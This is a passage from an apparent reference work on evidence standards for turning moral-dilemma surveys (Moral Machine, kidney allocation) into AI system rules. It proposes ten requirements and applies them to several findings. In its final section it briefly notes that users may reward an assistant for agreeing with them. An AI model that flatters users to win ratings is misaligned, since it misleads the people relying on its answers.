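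Different uses need different levels of evidence, so not every study has to meet all of them. Behavioral evidence can be enough to justify monitoring a model, while functional evidence strengthens the case for restricting it. A safety case that has to hold in unfamiliar conditions needs causal evidence.

The proposal's main idea also applies to vignettes, though they aren't its subject. The Moral Machine strongly supports the behavioral claim that its players spared the younger side 74.5% of the time. But the claim that people want cars to protect the young is about what would satisfy them in real use, and it needs evidence that the game didn't collect.

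### Ten requirements and four uses

The standards below are this reference's own proposal. They cover four uses of scenario data: raising a question for discussion, predicting public reaction, setting a default that people can change, and fixing a rule about whose interests count. A developer who treats the answers as the alignment target is using them in one of the last two ways.

A simple calculation shows why the standards should rise with the stakes. Suppose there is a probability *p* that a survey result is sound. Acting on it brings a benefit B if it is sound and does harm C if it isn't. Acting is worthwhile on average if:

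p × B > (1 − p) × C

p > C / (B + C)

If the harm from a mistake equals the benefit of a correct decision, as it might for an assistant's default tone, the developer needs to be more than 50% confident that the decision is correct. If the harm is nine times the benefit, the developer needs to be more than 90% confident. Nobody can put exact numbers on the harm and benefit of a kidney rule, but the threshold should be high because the harm falls on patients who can't undo it.

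| Requirement | Raise a question | Predict reaction | Set an adjustable default | Fix a rule about whose interests count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated claim and population | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Option to treat parties alike or decline | Not needed | Required | Required | Required |
| Same result under two fair wordings | Not needed | Required | Required | Required |
| Many sampled scenarios | Not needed | Required | Required | Required |
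| Date for revision | Not needed | Required | Required | Required |
| Repeat test with the same people | Not needed | Not needed | Required | Required |
| Review against rights and law | Not needed | Not needed | Required | Required, before the survey |
| Check of the model's conduct | Not needed | Not needed | Required | Required |
| Independent replication of the level of support | Not needed | Before quoting a percentage | Not needed | Required |
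| Real-stakes or after-the-fact benchmark | Not needed | Before quoting a percentage | After launch | Required |

Even the weakest use of scenario data needs a stated claim. In the *Supplementary material* to DIRECT, a reporting checklist, the health economists Ride, Goranitis and colleagues first ask researchers to describe the real decision, and the decision-maker, that an imaginary choice is meant to inform. According to the University of Melbourne's *Publication of the DIRECT checklist*, 45 international experts helped refine the list. The study population should be the people the decision affects, who for a driverless car include pedestrians as well as buyers.

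A wording is *fair* if people on both sides of the question would accept it before seeing the results. Arrow and colleagues hoped that opposing parties in a lawsuit could approve the key features of a survey in advance, and a developer could ask critics to do the same. The result is the *same* if the same option has a clear majority under both wordings, even if the percentages differ. A developer who only wants to predict reactions should make one of the wordings resemble a hostile headline, because many people will hear about the decision through such headlines.

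Some of the scenarios should differ only in how much is at stake, as in the test with the birds. In the kidney survey, if support for a patient who would gain 2 extra years is as high as for one who would gain 20, the participants probably aren't weighing years of life, and the developer shouldn't fit a weight to that factor.

A forecast does not need the repeat test, because it only has to predict how many people will be angry on a given day, even if some of them would feel differently a week later. But it needs a revision date, because the public's views can change before the car reaches the road.

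People's behavior after launch can serve as the benchmark for a default. For example, if an assistant points out factual errors in users' writing by default, the company could count how many people turn this off. A low count wouldn't prove that people approve, because many never look at the settings, so the company should also ask a sample of users.

A setting counts as adjustable only if the people it can harm can change it. Hospital staff may be able to switch off a rule that breaks ties in favor of younger patients, but a 60-year-old who loses a tie for a kidney can't. The rule is fixed for that patient, so the developer should meet the strictest standard. A car's rule for choosing between pedestrians is also fixed, even if the owner can select it from a menu, because the pedestrians can't change it.

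For the less demanding uses, a developer can weigh a partial failure against the other evidence, as Johnston and colleagues recommend. A survey used to support a fixed rule should have to meet every requirement. Even then, it would only qualify as evidence for whoever has the authority to make the rule, as the NOAA panel's surveys qualified as evidence for a court.

### The standards applied to four findings

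The table applies the standards to three findings from the Moral Machine and to the claim that people revise their beliefs non-minimally. It leaves out the revision date, which a developer sets when adopting a result.

| Check | Humans over animals | Young over old | High over low status | Non-minimal belief revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim and population | Clear claim, but only about pets; self-selected players | Clear claim; self-selected players | Clear claim about executives and homeless people; self-selected players | Depends on how researchers count changes; 182 people online |
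| Neutral option | Passed on the website's sliders | Mixed | Failed | Unclear: keeping every belief counted as inconsistent |
| Two fair wordings | Same result in the game and on the sliders; plain questions missing | Failed: the majority changed sides | Failed: most people preferred to ignore status | Failed across tasks |
| Many sampled scenarios | Many accidents, but one basic story | Same | Same | Nine scenarios |
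| Repeat test | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Replication of the level | Missing | Failed | Failed | Missing |
| Benchmark | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Rights and law | German rule agrees | German rule forbids it | German rule forbids it | No obvious conflict |
| Model's conduct | Fairly steady answers; conduct untested | Unsteady answers | Unsteady answers | Untested |
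| **Strongest use now** | **Predicting the direction of public reaction** | **Raising a question** | **Raising a question about bias** | **Raising a question** |

The preference for saving humans over animals has the strongest support, because Awad and colleagues found it both in the game and on the sliders. But the same people answered both, and Bigman and Gray left this comparison out of their survey. A manufacturer can safely expect anger if its car kills a person to spare a dog, but it shouldn't claim to know what percentage of people would object.

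The finding doesn't meet the standard for a fixed rule, but Germany's rule doesn't depend on it. Rule 7 of the German ethics commission already puts human life ahead of animal life in unavoidable accidents, and Awad and colleagues point out that the public agrees. A developer can follow the rule on the commission's authority and cite the survey as a sign that people will accept it. It would be a mistake to apply the finding more broadly, because saving a person before a pet in a crash doesn't imply that an AI system advising a farmer should ignore the suffering of pigs.

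A majority wanted cars to ignore age under two wordings of the question and to save the child under another. Awad and colleagues warn that a government that gives children no special status will have to explain why, and will face a strong backlash when a car sacrifices children. That's a good reason to prepare an explanation. But because the majority view changed with the wording, a government that favored children might also face a backlash, and nobody has yet measured which would be worse.

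The status result fails most clearly, because players themselves rejected it when they reached the sliders. The opposite finding, that most people want cars to ignore status, is much stronger. It held up under several wordings in British and American samples and agrees with the German rule. A manufacturer could use it to predict outrage at a car that favored executives. A company hardly needs a survey to justify leaving out a status detector, but the finding would still need a repeat test and samples from more countries before it could support a fixed rule.

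In belief-revision experiments, the neutral option would let participants leave the conflict unresolved or treat the rule as usually true. Vasileiou and colleagues found mostly non-minimal revisions, but other teams' experiments gave mixed results. The developer of an AI tutor therefore has reason to test whether students give up rules too readily, but not yet to assume that they do.

### Are the standards too strict?

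If a developer has to set a survey aside, someone at the company still has to decide what the car does, and that person's opinion hasn't passed any of the ten checks either. A strict standard could therefore let a few engineers' untested views replace those of thousands of people, flawed as the survey may be. Johnston and colleagues raise a similar complaint in economics, noting that people make some of the same odd choices in real markets as in surveys, yet economists accept market data at face value.

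The best reply is to hold the developer's own choice to the same standard. At least five of the requirements also apply to a rule that an engineer proposes without survey data: a stated claim, a benchmark, a review against rights and law, a check of the model's conduct and a revision date. The engineer should also have to word the rule in a way its critics would call fair. If neither the survey nor the engineer's proposal passes, the company can often avoid making the distinction. For example, a car that doesn't estimate pedestrians' ages still has to hit someone in a true dilemma, but its manufacturer hasn't decided that one age group matters less.

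Some programs can't avoid the distinction. A kidney program, for example, has to rank its patients somehow, and leaving out a disputed feature gives more weight to the others. In such cases, a publicly accountable body should make the decision after reviewing the survey and its faults.

Strict standards are also expensive. The NOAA panel expected its conditions to limit surveys to fairly large spills, and small AI companies would likewise struggle to afford them. The panel proposed that the government carefully value a few standard spills. Later surveys could then ask whether people would pay more or less to prevent a new spill than to prevent Standard Spill A. A public body could do the same for AI by studying perhaps twenty allocation cases thoroughly and publishing the results. A small developer would then only have to ask people whether its new case seems easier or harder to accept than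 a standard one. Surveys are also better suited to this kind of comparison. The panel reported that market researchers find them better at estimating relative demand than absolute demand. Similarly, results are consistent across the trolley studies on which sacrifice is worse, but not on how many people accept it.

Companies could also use strict standards as an excuse. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that calls for more evidence delayed the regulation of tobacco and fossil fuels long after the harm was apparent. A manufacturer that wanted to rank pedestrians by status could object that the studies favoring equal treatment lack a repeat test. Gupta and colleagues answer that weak evidence can justify precautions as long as nobody describes it as strong. By the same reasoning, a poor survey can justify delaying a rule that would put some people's lives below others', though it could never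 justify introducing one.

### Are they strict enough?

The opposite worry is that a loose standard lets a majority's prejudice pass as a scientific finding. The preference for executives over homeless people came from a very large study published in *Nature*. A developer in a hurry could easily have treated the study's size as reason enough to use the result.

A neutral option would have revealed this mistake. Bigman and Gray observe that people whose behavior perpetuates inequality often support equality when asked directly. But some people are openly prejudiced. If most people in a town would deny kidneys to immigrants, that finding might hold under every wording, recur in new samples and match how the town votes, and such consistent results would only make the prejudice look more respectable.

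When a fixed rule is at stake, the rights review has to come before the survey, and no level of public support should outweigh it. If the law forbids ranking patients by origin, the hospital has no reason to ask the public how to do it. Researchers may still want to study prejudice about origin, but their results should inform discussion of that prejudice, not the model's rules.

Existing law won't catch everything, and sometimes the law itself is unjust. A survey can then help make the case for changing it, though that decision belongs to legislators. The law also leaves many questions open. Germany's Rule 9, for example, permits programming that reduces the number of injuries but doesn't require it, and Awad and colleagues point out that such programming would have strong public support. Surveys are probably most useful for questions like this, where several policies would respect everyone's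 rights and the public has to live with one of them.

Prejudice seems the greater of the two dangers for rules about whose interests count, since the people who lose are often the ones the majority cares about least. The case for relaxing the standards is stronger for an assistant's tone or level of detail, because a decent survey of users is likely to be more accurate than an engineer's guess and a mistake is easy to reverse.

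### Assemblies, experts and users

Vignettes are only one way to find out what a system should do. Another is a *citizens' assembly*, in which perhaps a hundred members of the public, usually selected partly by lottery, hear evidence and discuss a question over several days. Members can reject the question, ask what happens to patients who miss out, or propose an option that no researcher had thought of. In an assembly, P18, who saw little difference between one dependent and two, could have discussed that view with other members, and some of them, or P18, might have changed their minds.

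A citizens' assembly is a poor way to measure public opinion. A hundred people are too few for a precise estimate, and their answers are no longer independent after they have spent days talking to each other. Their conclusions show what some citizens think after learning a lot about kidneys, which may differ from what the public will accept. Developers should prefer an assembly for getting informed judgments and a survey for predicting complaints.

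Some surveys come to resemble an assembly but lack its advantages. Arrow and colleagues warned that if researchers lose many participants and then exclude many more, those who remain may be "interested and specially instructed quasi-experts." The trolley study that excluded 80.6% of its sample had a good scientific reason. But a hospital that excluded that many people from a survey would no longer be hearing from the public, and the remaining participants still wouldn't have discussed the questions with each other, as members of an assembly do.

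Experts are best at questions of fact. Transplant doctors can estimate how many years each patient would gain, and lawyers can say which criteria are illegal. The NOAA panel suggested comparing a survey with the judgment of an expert panel to check whether participants were reasonably well informed. If doctors and the public disagree about a patient who drinks, the public may have misunderstood the medical risk, and the hospital can explain it and ask again. If they still disagree, it may be about whether patients are to blame for their illness, which medical training doesn't settle. Philosophers can help separate the arguments, but the wording and order of cases affect their judgments too.

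Feedback from real use involves real stakes, and it can reveal problems that nobody put in a vignette, such as a ranking that keeps passing over patients whose records are incomplete. But it arrives only after the system has affected people, which makes it a bad way to discover that a kidney rule is unjust. It also comes mostly from users, who often aren't the people the system harms. Doctors who find the software convenient may rate it highly while the patients it ranks last never learn that it exists. Users may also reward an assistant for agreeing with them when they rate its answers.

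A kidney program could use all four. A survey of many sampled cases would show where the public is divided, perhaps over dependents and drinking. Doctors and lawyers would then remove the options that rest on medical mistakes or break the law, and an assembly would discuss the rest, recommend a rule and give its reasons. After the hospital adopted a rule, it would compare the software's rankings with those reasons and invite complaints from patients as well as staff. P5's choice of Patient B would count in the survey, but the assembly could find P5's reason more persuasive than the twelve votes for Patient A.
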